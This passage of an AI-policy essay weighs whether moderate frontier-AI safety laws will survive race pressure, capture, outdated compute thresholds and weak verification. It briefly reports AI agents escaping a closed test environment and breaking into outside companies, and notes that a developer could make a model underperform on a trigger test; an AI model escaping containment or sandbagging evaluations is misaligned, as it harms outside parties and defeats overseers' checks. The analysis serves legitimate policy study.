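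Two of his cases show the difference. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines invested in networks that depended on deregulation. Reversing it would have meant recreating the agency and wrecking those investments. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but no strong group formed to defend the simpler system, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

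An AI safety law could follow the airline pattern if auditors build firms around it, developers hire compliance staff and state agencies learn to use the reports. Bloomberg Government valued the AI governance industry at $227 million in March 2025 and said preemption could eliminate it. This is some evidence that such laws have defenders, but not powerful ones. The whole industry was less than half the size of the yearly revenue of a single developer at the $500 million threshold, and much of its work is unrelated to frontier models.

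The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, is a more encouraging example. Lehane notes that President Biden created it and President Trump strengthened it, so it outlasted a change of party that ended much of Biden's AI policy. Both companies and security officials find its technical staff useful. Its survival is weaker evidence that binding duties would last, because its testing has depended mainly on developers' cooperation.

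Feedback also takes time. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act before it took effect, so few people had built anything that depended on it. California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. If Patashnik is right, these laws are most vulnerable now, while companies have barely begun to adapt to them.

### The three promises of deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that dropping a rule would not win a decisive lead over China. If it did, the rule would not last, even with low costs and useful defenders. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposing belief that a country should remove safety oversight now, win the AI race, and write the rules later from a position of strength. He attributes three promises to this belief and thinks each is false.

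Abiri disputes the promise that faster development produces a lasting lead, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly. On a popular ranking in which users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this to falling computing costs, open publication and researchers changing employers. He also thinks export controls on chips pushed Chinese firms to use their hardware more efficiently.

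These figures end in early 2025, and ranking scores are a poor measure of how many months one country leads another. A later Commerce Department analysis, reported by Axios, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. This estimate supports Abiri's claim that leads last months, not years, but also suggests that the gap had not closed.

Abiri only partly answers the claim that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri's best evidence concerns well-run procedures. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set fixed timetables and let the regulator charge fees to pay for more staff. Both cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but neither compares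 regulation with having none.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He presents a survey as early data on AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets. The claim that better data standards save time comes from IBM, which sells governance products. He also points out that China regulates its own developers. Chinese safety reviews held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. The delay is good evidence that China's industry is regulated, but it is also an example of a rule slowing a company down. Moderate rules can last without speeding up innovation if they burden companies only slightly.

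Abiri mainly disputes the promise that winning the AI race makes a country safer. In the near term, he argues, deregulation removes the labels, disclosure duties and liability that make it harder to spread disinformation. Over one to three years, it lets models that could help design biological weapons reach more people. In the longer term, it encourages governments to deploy very capable systems that nobody can reliably control. At every stage, whatever the leader builds soon reaches its adversaries through theft, copying or open release. When countries respond to each other's deregulation with their own, they all become less safe, an outcome he calls mutually assured deregulation.

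Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri, because safeguards on the leading models then provide only a short delay, as they do when open models follow close behind. He can reply that some safeguards, such as security rules for model weights, slow diffusion itself, and that a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### A competition with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, criticize the race metaphor. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon. Military AI has no such endpoint, they argue, because each side can keep improving and copying the other. In their view, a country could win only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest or a credible threat of annihilation, and officials who mean that should say so.

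Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's progress can help its competitors advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach could work, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

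Supporters of this view admit that some technical leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Computing power does too, to some extent, so part of the American lead may last longer than the quick copying of methods suggests.

The most serious exception is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which does the same in turn. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would bring a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would limit growth. They also expect a rival to catch up once its own systems start improving themselves.

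Small delays can matter even in a race without a finish line, because the gap they create depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a rival stays exactly eight months behind. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every eight months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If it doubles every two months, the leader is sixteen times as capable. A lead of a few months is therefore modest at ordinary rates of progress but could be decisive at extreme ones, so people who expect rapid self-improvement have a consistent reason to care about small delays.

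### When officials believe in the race

Those who expect moderate rules to erode can accept nearly all of this and still reply that politicians act on the race they believe in, whether or not it exists. Abiri, Arbel and Tokson show at most that governments would be wrong to drop moderate rules, and governments might drop them anyway.

Arbel and Tokson's own evidence supports the reply. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that had required basic safety reporting from AI companies, even though reporting is among the least burdensome measures in the centrist package. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Secretary of Defense Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Democrats use similar language. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that falling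 behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

The belief that countries are in a race can also be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. After a few rounds, officials who at first doubted there was a race would see good evidence of one. Abiri adds a psychological reason, which is that people tend to see one side's gain as the other's loss even when both could benefit. Publishing an article that corrects the reasoning does not remove this bias.

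The belief that countries are racing to develop AI has not always defeated regulation. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws cited competition with China, but the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. A statute is also harder to undo than Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor could revoke with a signature.

Supporters of moderate rules can also use the race to argue for them. In Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026), Lehane argued that one rulebook for frontier models would help the United States keep its lead. That argument may persuade officials who would never accept that the race is imaginary. But it makes support for the rules depend on their effect on competitiveness, so the same officials could turn against them if a Chinese model took the lead.

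## The view that moderate rules will survive but lose their force

A government that fears falling behind can keep its safety rules on the books but let them require very little. Repeal attracts attention and opposition, while keeping weak rules lets legislators say they acted and companies say they are regulated. Complying with the state laws costs companies little, partly because the laws largely mirror what companies already did, and people who expect this outcome see that as a warning sign.

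### Rules that the industry helps to write

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much stricter limits on AI companies, argues that this could happen to frontier AI law. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, the institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned that defeating the moratorium would not be enough, because Congress could still pass a law that required basic disclosures from developers and stopped states from requiring more. It argued that such a law would be as harmful as no regulation, because it would make the industry's conduct look legitimate and block the states that were writing stricter rules.

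Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew to ban its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington State eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation. Many campaigners had wanted to stop the police from using the technology at all. Brennan and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what they call a minor safety provision in SB 1047.

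The Washington case shows that a company can back a mild law when campaigners want a strict one, but not that a ban would have passed without Microsoft. If the realistic alternative was no law, Microsoft's support may have produced a weak rule without preventing a strong one.

AI Now's argument therefore depends heavily on preemption. States can still pass stronger laws under a weak federal law unless it sets a ceiling on their rules. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* says that such standards "effectively function as a moratorium". Other groups applied the same reasoning to the Great American AI Act, the broad June 2026 proposal from which the FRONTIER Act was drawn (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). More than 130 groups signed a letter against the Great American AI Act, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask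 Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The letter, Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), called the ban on state rules the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping".

There is some evidence that officials would let the industry lead. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, as Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* reported. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argued that AI executives welcome regulation as long as they design it, and noted that Altman had recently asked for a "lighter touch". In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares the companies' proposals with Meta's self-governance initiatives from around 2018. She says these seemed intended mainly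 to hold off government scrutiny, and that juries later heard evidence that Meta had hidden harm to children.

But the reactions to the federal proposals don't fit a simple story of capture. The technology trade group NetChoice objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets, while AI safety groups favoured the measure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. He shares AI Now's objection to the ceiling but doesn't think the safety duties are merely cosmetic.

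A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is hollow, since it may support a strict rule that it already meets. Comparing drafts of a bill to see which duties disappeared after companies objected would be more useful. People also need to agree on what a law is for before they call it hollow. AI Now wants bans on the worst uses of AI, limits on data collection, testing before and during use, and stronger antitrust enforcement. A frontier safety law could make a catastrophe less likely without achieving any of these.

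### Thresholds that miss new methods

A law can also lose its force without any lobbying, because the technology changes in ways the law doesn't measure. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They can then improve it by training it further, connecting it to tools, or letting it use more computation each time it answers. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 rely heavily on this last kind of computation, called inference.

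Legal thresholds for training computation come from a time when more pretraining was the main way to get a better model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that such figures appealed to regulators because pretraining needed huge quantities of scarce chips. Officials could find the most capable models by looking for the largest training runs and leave everybody else alone. Caputo argued in early 2025 that the returns from pretraining seemed to be shrinking while reasoning models kept improving. Whether pretraining has slowed is disputed, but his concern holds as long as other methods add capabilities that a count of training computation leaves out.

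In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The second model's training compute would be one hundredth of the American threshold.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests roughly estimating a model's capabilities from a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference computation, so more of one can make up for less of the other. With equal weights and invented figures, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^14 per answer scores 26 + 14 = 40. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10^16 per answer also scores 24 + 16 = 40, but only the first was trained with enough computation to reach the threshold. The second uses a hundred times as much computation per answer,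 which would make it expensive to offer to millions of people but would matter much less to an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

The wording of a law affects the size of this gap. The European law counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, which might include some training after the initial stage, but Caputo thinks the phrase would have to be read quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models. Officials may not notice, because regulators in the European Union and the United States have relied on figures reported by developers, without independent technical checks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

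Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks lawmakers have made this mistake repeatedly. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the drafters of the EU's AI Act began by regulating particular applications, then added rules for general-purpose models late in the process when those models became important. The industry then moved towards inference, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. SB 1047 would have become outdated even faster. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Winter and Bullock point out that within months DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. The model cost more than that to develop, but the run was still far below the limit.

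The problem is less severe for the leading developers than for those just behind them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. As long as that is true, a threshold will cover them. A smaller company that builds a dangerous model cheaply is easier to miss. The revenue tests in centrist laws widen this gap, since a company below New York's $500 million limit avoids the heavier duties however capable its model is.

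### Duties a company writes for itself

A developer held only to its own safety framework can comply by weakening it, as the earlier example of shortened testing showed, unless it has other duties that prevent this. Suppose a company tests how much its models increase a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, and its framework sets a limit of 10 percentage points. The company promises not to release a model above the limit until it adds safeguards that would take three months. Its new model scores 14, and a rival is about to launch. The company raises the limit to 20, publishes the change with a short explanation, and releases the model the next day.

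Whether this breaks the law depends on which duties the law contains:

| What the law requires | Release at 14, limit still 10 | Release at 14, limit raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Legal | Legal |
| Publish it and follow it | Illegal | Legal |
| Also pass an audit of compliance | Illegal, and easier to detect | Legal |
| Also pass an audit of adequacy | Illegal, and easier to detect | Legal only if the auditor accepts 20 |
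| Also meet a regulator's limit of 10 | Illegal | Illegal |

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may even discourage clear promises. A rival whose framework promises only "appropriate safeguards" could release a model that scores 14 without revising that framework, while the company that committed to a specific number would risk a penalty. Lawyers at both companies would have reason to prefer the vaguer text.

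Public disclosure helps somewhat, since journalists, customers and staff can see that the limit has doubled. But staff who know why may hesitate to say so. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's protection for employees who disclose catastrophic risks covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks. California's general law protects any employee who reports a violation, but raising the limit is not a violation. An engineer without those duties who warned officials about the increase might have neither protection.

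A good reason to let companies write these plans is that they know more about their models than legislators do, and a fixed rule can require a useless test long after researchers have found a better one. Bullock (2026) describes a more general version, called management-based regulation, in which companies must reduce risks but have broad discretion over how. The company in the example might also have honestly concluded that its old test exaggerated the danger. A law that prohibited any loosening would keep bad tests in place, so somebody has to judge whether a change is justified. Leading developers have already revised their frameworks, and under a purely self-written duty they make that judgement themselves.

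### Ways to keep the rules strong

Minimum standards set by a regulator are the most direct remedy. In the example, a public limit of 10 would have stopped the release whatever the company's framework said. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards for audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But it is hard to know where to set the limit. Leicht says he couldn't confidently tell the US government what comprehensive AI regulation should contain, because that depends on technical trends that nobody can predict reliably. When Johnson raised a similar doubt about Congress, Rep. Ted Lieu replied that, by that reasoning, Congress could never regulate medicine, energy or aircraft. An expert agency could set the limits, but companies would then have reason to lobby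 it.

Thresholds can also change as the technology does. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models count as frontier models, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can pass a law. They admit that this flexibility has a political drawback. Early versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and they think its drafters probably added the $100 million test to assure start-ups that the law would not apply to them. A fixed threshold can help a law win support, but the law can then become obsolete as the technology changes. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also limited how much power Congress can give agencies, and a regulator with the power to tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too.

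Counting inference would address the gap more directly. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report unusually heavy use of a model, for example when running it has taken more computation than training it did. If the count included all customers, ordinary use could trigger a report. A model trained with 10^25 operations that uses 10^15 per answer would reach that level after ten billion answers. Officials would then need to know what people were using the model for, which Caputo accepts is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. Ansari finds that the technology behind fifteen of twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or control inference is already in commercial use. However, Ansari assumes a cooperative company and users without great technical skill, and none of the twenty would work well enough against a capable state running its own models.

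A third possibility is a conditional rule, which takes effect only when models reach a stated level of ability. Leicht is sceptical. If the condition is vague, companies can't tell when the rule applies, and if it is a specific test, a developer could deliberately make its model underperform. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

Audits of adequacy avoid some of these problems because an auditor can judge each framework in light of current methods. The auditor must be independent, since one that depends on the developer for future business has a reason to accept the higher limit. Auditors also need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. If the company in the example recorded its reasons for the new limit only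 after the release, an auditor could not tell whether evidence or the rival's launch had led to the change.

### Light rules as preparation for stronger ones

Winter and Bullock defend light rules even if they constrain little at first. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid strict regulation now while spending heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They think that very powerful AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that government will eventually have to oversee it. Hiring experts, arranging secure ways to share information and writing workable legal powers take years. If officials wait until the danger is obvious, they may have to act without knowing how, and companies would also suffer from clumsy rules.

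The best example offered for this view is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers to report safety test results and the measures protecting their model weights. By one estimate, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the rule itself. The government still abandoned it before it took effect, after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Light rules have to stay in force long enough for officials to learn from them before they can build expertise.

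The government would also learn very little from required reports if it lacked the staff to read them. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports, so they would assign reporting to the federal government and leave public transparency to the states for now. They also say Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

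Leicht supports transparency rules but thinks asking for nothing else is politically risky, because advocates who describe AI as an enormous danger and then propose small measures give politicians little reason to join them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, have a related worry about quick fixes, which they compare to software shortcuts that make each later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Winter and Bullock reply that more sweeping proposals, such as a treaty against frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

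The disagreement is over whether a light rule improves officials' knowledge by more than it reduces the chance of a strong law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a light rule there is a 50% chance that Congress passes a strong law after a serious warning, and a 20% chance that officials then know enough to make it work. The chance of a strong law that works is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Now suppose a light rule doubles the officials' chance to 40% but makes Congress more complacent. If the chance of a strong law falls to 30%, the light rule helps, because the result rises to 12%, but if it falls to 20%, the result drops to 8%. No one has measured either effect well for AI. A ceiling on state laws makes the worse outcome more likely, because states could not step in if Congress failed to act.

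### How to tell a hollow rule from a modest one that works

Several obvious signs of whether rules still have force are misleading. An unchanged framework may mean that the law did nothing or that it kept the framework from being weakened. A year without fines could mean that everybody complied or that nobody checked. The number of published documents is also weak evidence, because it mainly shows that companies can write them.

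Coverage is easier to assess. An outside body could use capability tests to list the most capable models each year, then calculate what share of them the law covers. If that share falls while the threshold stays the same, the law is becoming obsolete. Incident reporting can be checked in a similar way. The duty to report is ineffective if journalists, security researchers or the victims of an attack keep finding serious incidents that developers should have reported and did not. If officials first hear about incidents from developers, and sometimes warn other companies as a result, the duty is useful even though it does not block any releases.

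Auditors should occasionally find a large developer's precautions inadequate. If they never do, the developers may all be excellent, but it would also be worth asking who pays the auditors and what happens to those who object. A finding that led a company to repeat a test or delay a release would be good evidence that the rule has some force.

A fair comparison is harder to find. Companies tend to follow the same safety practices in every state, so comparing California with a state that has no law would reveal little. Comparing developers just above and just below a revenue threshold would be better, although few companies are close to it and the larger ones differ in other ways. The most informative cases are when a company wants to relax its safety practices, such as after a rival releases a stronger model. If internal records showed that the company had planned to shorten its testing but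 kept the full period because of the law, even a modest rule would have changed its conduct.

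## The view that moderate rules need an agreement between rivals

A company has the most reason to fight a long testing requirement when its rival tests for less time. Some people conclude that any safeguard that is a real burden will last only if competitors accept it too. Between countries, this requires an agreement, which does little unless each side believes the other is keeping it.

### When the problem is trust

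In the original two-developer game, a developer that cut the safeguard alone got 4. Suppose it gets only 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. This could happen if the developer that skips its tests is also the most likely to suffer the accident those tests would have prevented.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A cuts** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by keeping the safeguard if B keeps it, but still does better by cutting if B cuts, since 1 is more than 0. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the safeguard. Keeping it brings A an average of 3*p*, and cutting it brings 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 1.5*p*. Keeping is better when 3*p* is larger than 1 + 1.5*p*, which happens when *p* is above two thirds.

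Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Once both developers are careful, neither gains by becoming careless, so they need no fines to stay careful. But if both are careless, neither gains by becoming careful alone, and suspicion of each other is enough to keep them careless. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful expects a payoff of 1.8 from keeping the safeguard and 1.9 from cutting it, so it cuts the safeguard, even though it would much prefer that both were careful.

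In the original game, a national law that bound only A left B free to take advantage. In this version, such a law gives B a reason to be careful too, but only if B expects it to last. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's government will repeal the law and that A will then cut the safeguard, B's confidence in A is only 50%, so B cuts the safeguard too.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much developers expect to gain from an uncontested lead. A company that believes the first to build very powerful AI will win the whole market may value that lead at 4 or more. Reassurance would not restrain such a company, so an agreement would also need penalties.

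### Calls to slow down together

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, who had usually favoured faster development, said afterwards that companies might have to pace it to give society time to adapt.

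A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 people had signed at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

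The signers asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for a pause, so their companies gave up nothing when they signed. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a product ready for release. But in the trust game, learning that senior people at a rival would also prefer mutual caution is a reason to raise *p*.

In September, Amodei set out a plan in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that it has three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to the outside evaluators, but it could not do the same for the other two steps, which need rivals and foreign governments to take part.

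The historian Niall Ferguson argues, in Koonin's summary, that the races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to détente, an easing of hostility, between the United States and China, built on AI arms control. He draws on the history of nuclear brinkmanship and arms control. The détente of the 1970s is encouraging in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 while remaining enemies, so a workable agreement doesn't require friendship. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues consider the danger just as serious, but they think past arms control is a poor model for AI and would rather build a coalition of countries to defend against it.

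### What competition law allows

Competing companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development risk breaking antitrust law. US courts read the Sherman Act of 1890 as forbidding agreements between competitors that restrain trade unreasonably, and a promise by rivals to delay better products resembles a cartel's promise to produce less. A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. European Union law has a similar prohibition, but exempts agreements that benefit consumers and meet several other conditions.

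Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they had colluded with Daimler on diesel emissions. The carmakers had technology to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. AI developers that negotiated a common safety standard in private could likewise choose one that they could all meet easily.

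The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Rivals can usually develop common tests, and they can warn one another about dangers if they don't share prices or product plans. They can also jointly ask a government for regulation, as "Pacing the Frontier" does, and any company may decide on its own to slow down. But an explicit agreement on the pace of development, which is part of Amodei's plan, would probably need an exemption from Congress. A statute that set the same limit for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

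### Whether anyone could check

Koonin's main objection to an international agreement is that nobody could verify it. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have contained with some success because making them leaves physical traces. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit enrichment plants and measure stocks of uranium, while satellites and seismic stations can detect other signs. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the inspectors for a time. AI offers much less to inspect. A data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone with a copy of the finished model can send it across the world.

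He places biological weapons between the two. A small laboratory may be enough to make them, but companies that produce DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Others would also notice if a government vaccinated its population before an attack. Koonin fears that AI is weakening even these checks by helping people design sequences that screening databases would not recognise.

One of Koonin's examples is a model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, trained on rented computers. People who would monitor chips and data centres can reply that this model is small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. With 15 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, one sixteenth of the usual American threshold of 10^26. The earlier example of a run at that threshold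 used ten thousand chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw about ten megawatts, and only a few companies in the world can make such chips.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) described how such monitoring might work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights the chip was processing. The developer would keep records detailed enough to show how its declared training runs had produced those weights. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large uncounted stock. Inspectors could collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's records. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were working on a secret run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96).

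The sample gives no information about chips that inspectors don't know exist, and governments have had trouble keeping track of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large customer of the chip designer Nvidia. Agents from the US Commerce Department spent months investigating whether it had smuggled restricted chips to China. If American officials struggle to track chips that an American company designed, they would find it even harder to count the chips that China makes for itself.

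But verification can help even when it is imperfect. In the original game, cutting alone brings 4. A careful developer might, however, have an even chance of discovering in time that its rival has cut. If it did discover this, it would cut too, and both would get 1. Cutting against a careful rival would then bring an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the careful developer would average 0.5 instead of 0. This turns the original game into a trust game. It also takes less trust than before, because keeping the safeguard is better whenever *p* is above one half. If the chance of discovery is 80%, *p* need only be above one in eight. If the chance of discovery is below one third, cutting remains the better choice whatever the rival does.

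| Chance of discovering a cut in time | Trust needed to keep the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | Above 50% |
| 80% | Above 12.5% |

The careful side must discover a violation early enough to respond, and chip monitoring would reveal only some kinds. It could show that a company had trained a larger model than it declared, but not whether the company had spent six weeks looking for dangerous abilities or had left something out of an incident report. Hardware monitoring therefore suits a pause or a limit on computing power better than it suits the centrist package. To check each other's testing, governments would have to exchange results or admit foreign experts to their laboratories, and each government would worry about losing secrets. Publication avoids part of this problem, since an official in Beijing can read a safety framework that a Californian company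 has posted online.

Koonin accepts international agreements on narrow subjects where the harm would be severe and a ban would sacrifice few benefits. His candidates include weapons that operate without meaningful human control, AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, because inspectors could verify more if they could see what a model had learned.

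### Widening the lead instead

Export controls on advanced chips can reduce the pressure without the rival's consent. If Chinese developers have less computing power, American ones may have a longer lead and be able to use some of it for testing. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a longer lead allows more caution, supports this reasoning.

American policy has been too unsteady for anyone to rely on such a lead. In December 2025, as Lau and colleagues recount, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, the department tightened controls with a rule aimed at Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in overseas data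 centres. House leaders of both parties then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One measure under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Critics object that controls intensify the race they are meant to make safer. This could happen in the same model, because greater enmity reduces the safety a leader can choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, the level falls to 0.5. Nobody has measured either change. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Xi met Trump three days later and still called for more cooperation on AI safety, so the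 dispute did not end the talks.

Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build a domestic alternative. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, Washington will lose some of its ability to limit China's computing power, and the foreign supply chain that Shavit's inspectors would watch will matter less. But some tools that enforce controls could also help inspectors. For example, Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud companies will have to verify where its chips are.

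A longer lead lets a government or company take precautions with less risk of being overtaken, but it can use the whole lead to go faster instead. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their progress is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If a country follows this advice without domestic safeguards, its export controls will not lead to any extra testing.

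### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said soon afterwards that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

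The closest the talks came to the centrist package was a speech on 10 November, in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Trump then announced they would create "joint guardrails". He didn't say what these would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Trump also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

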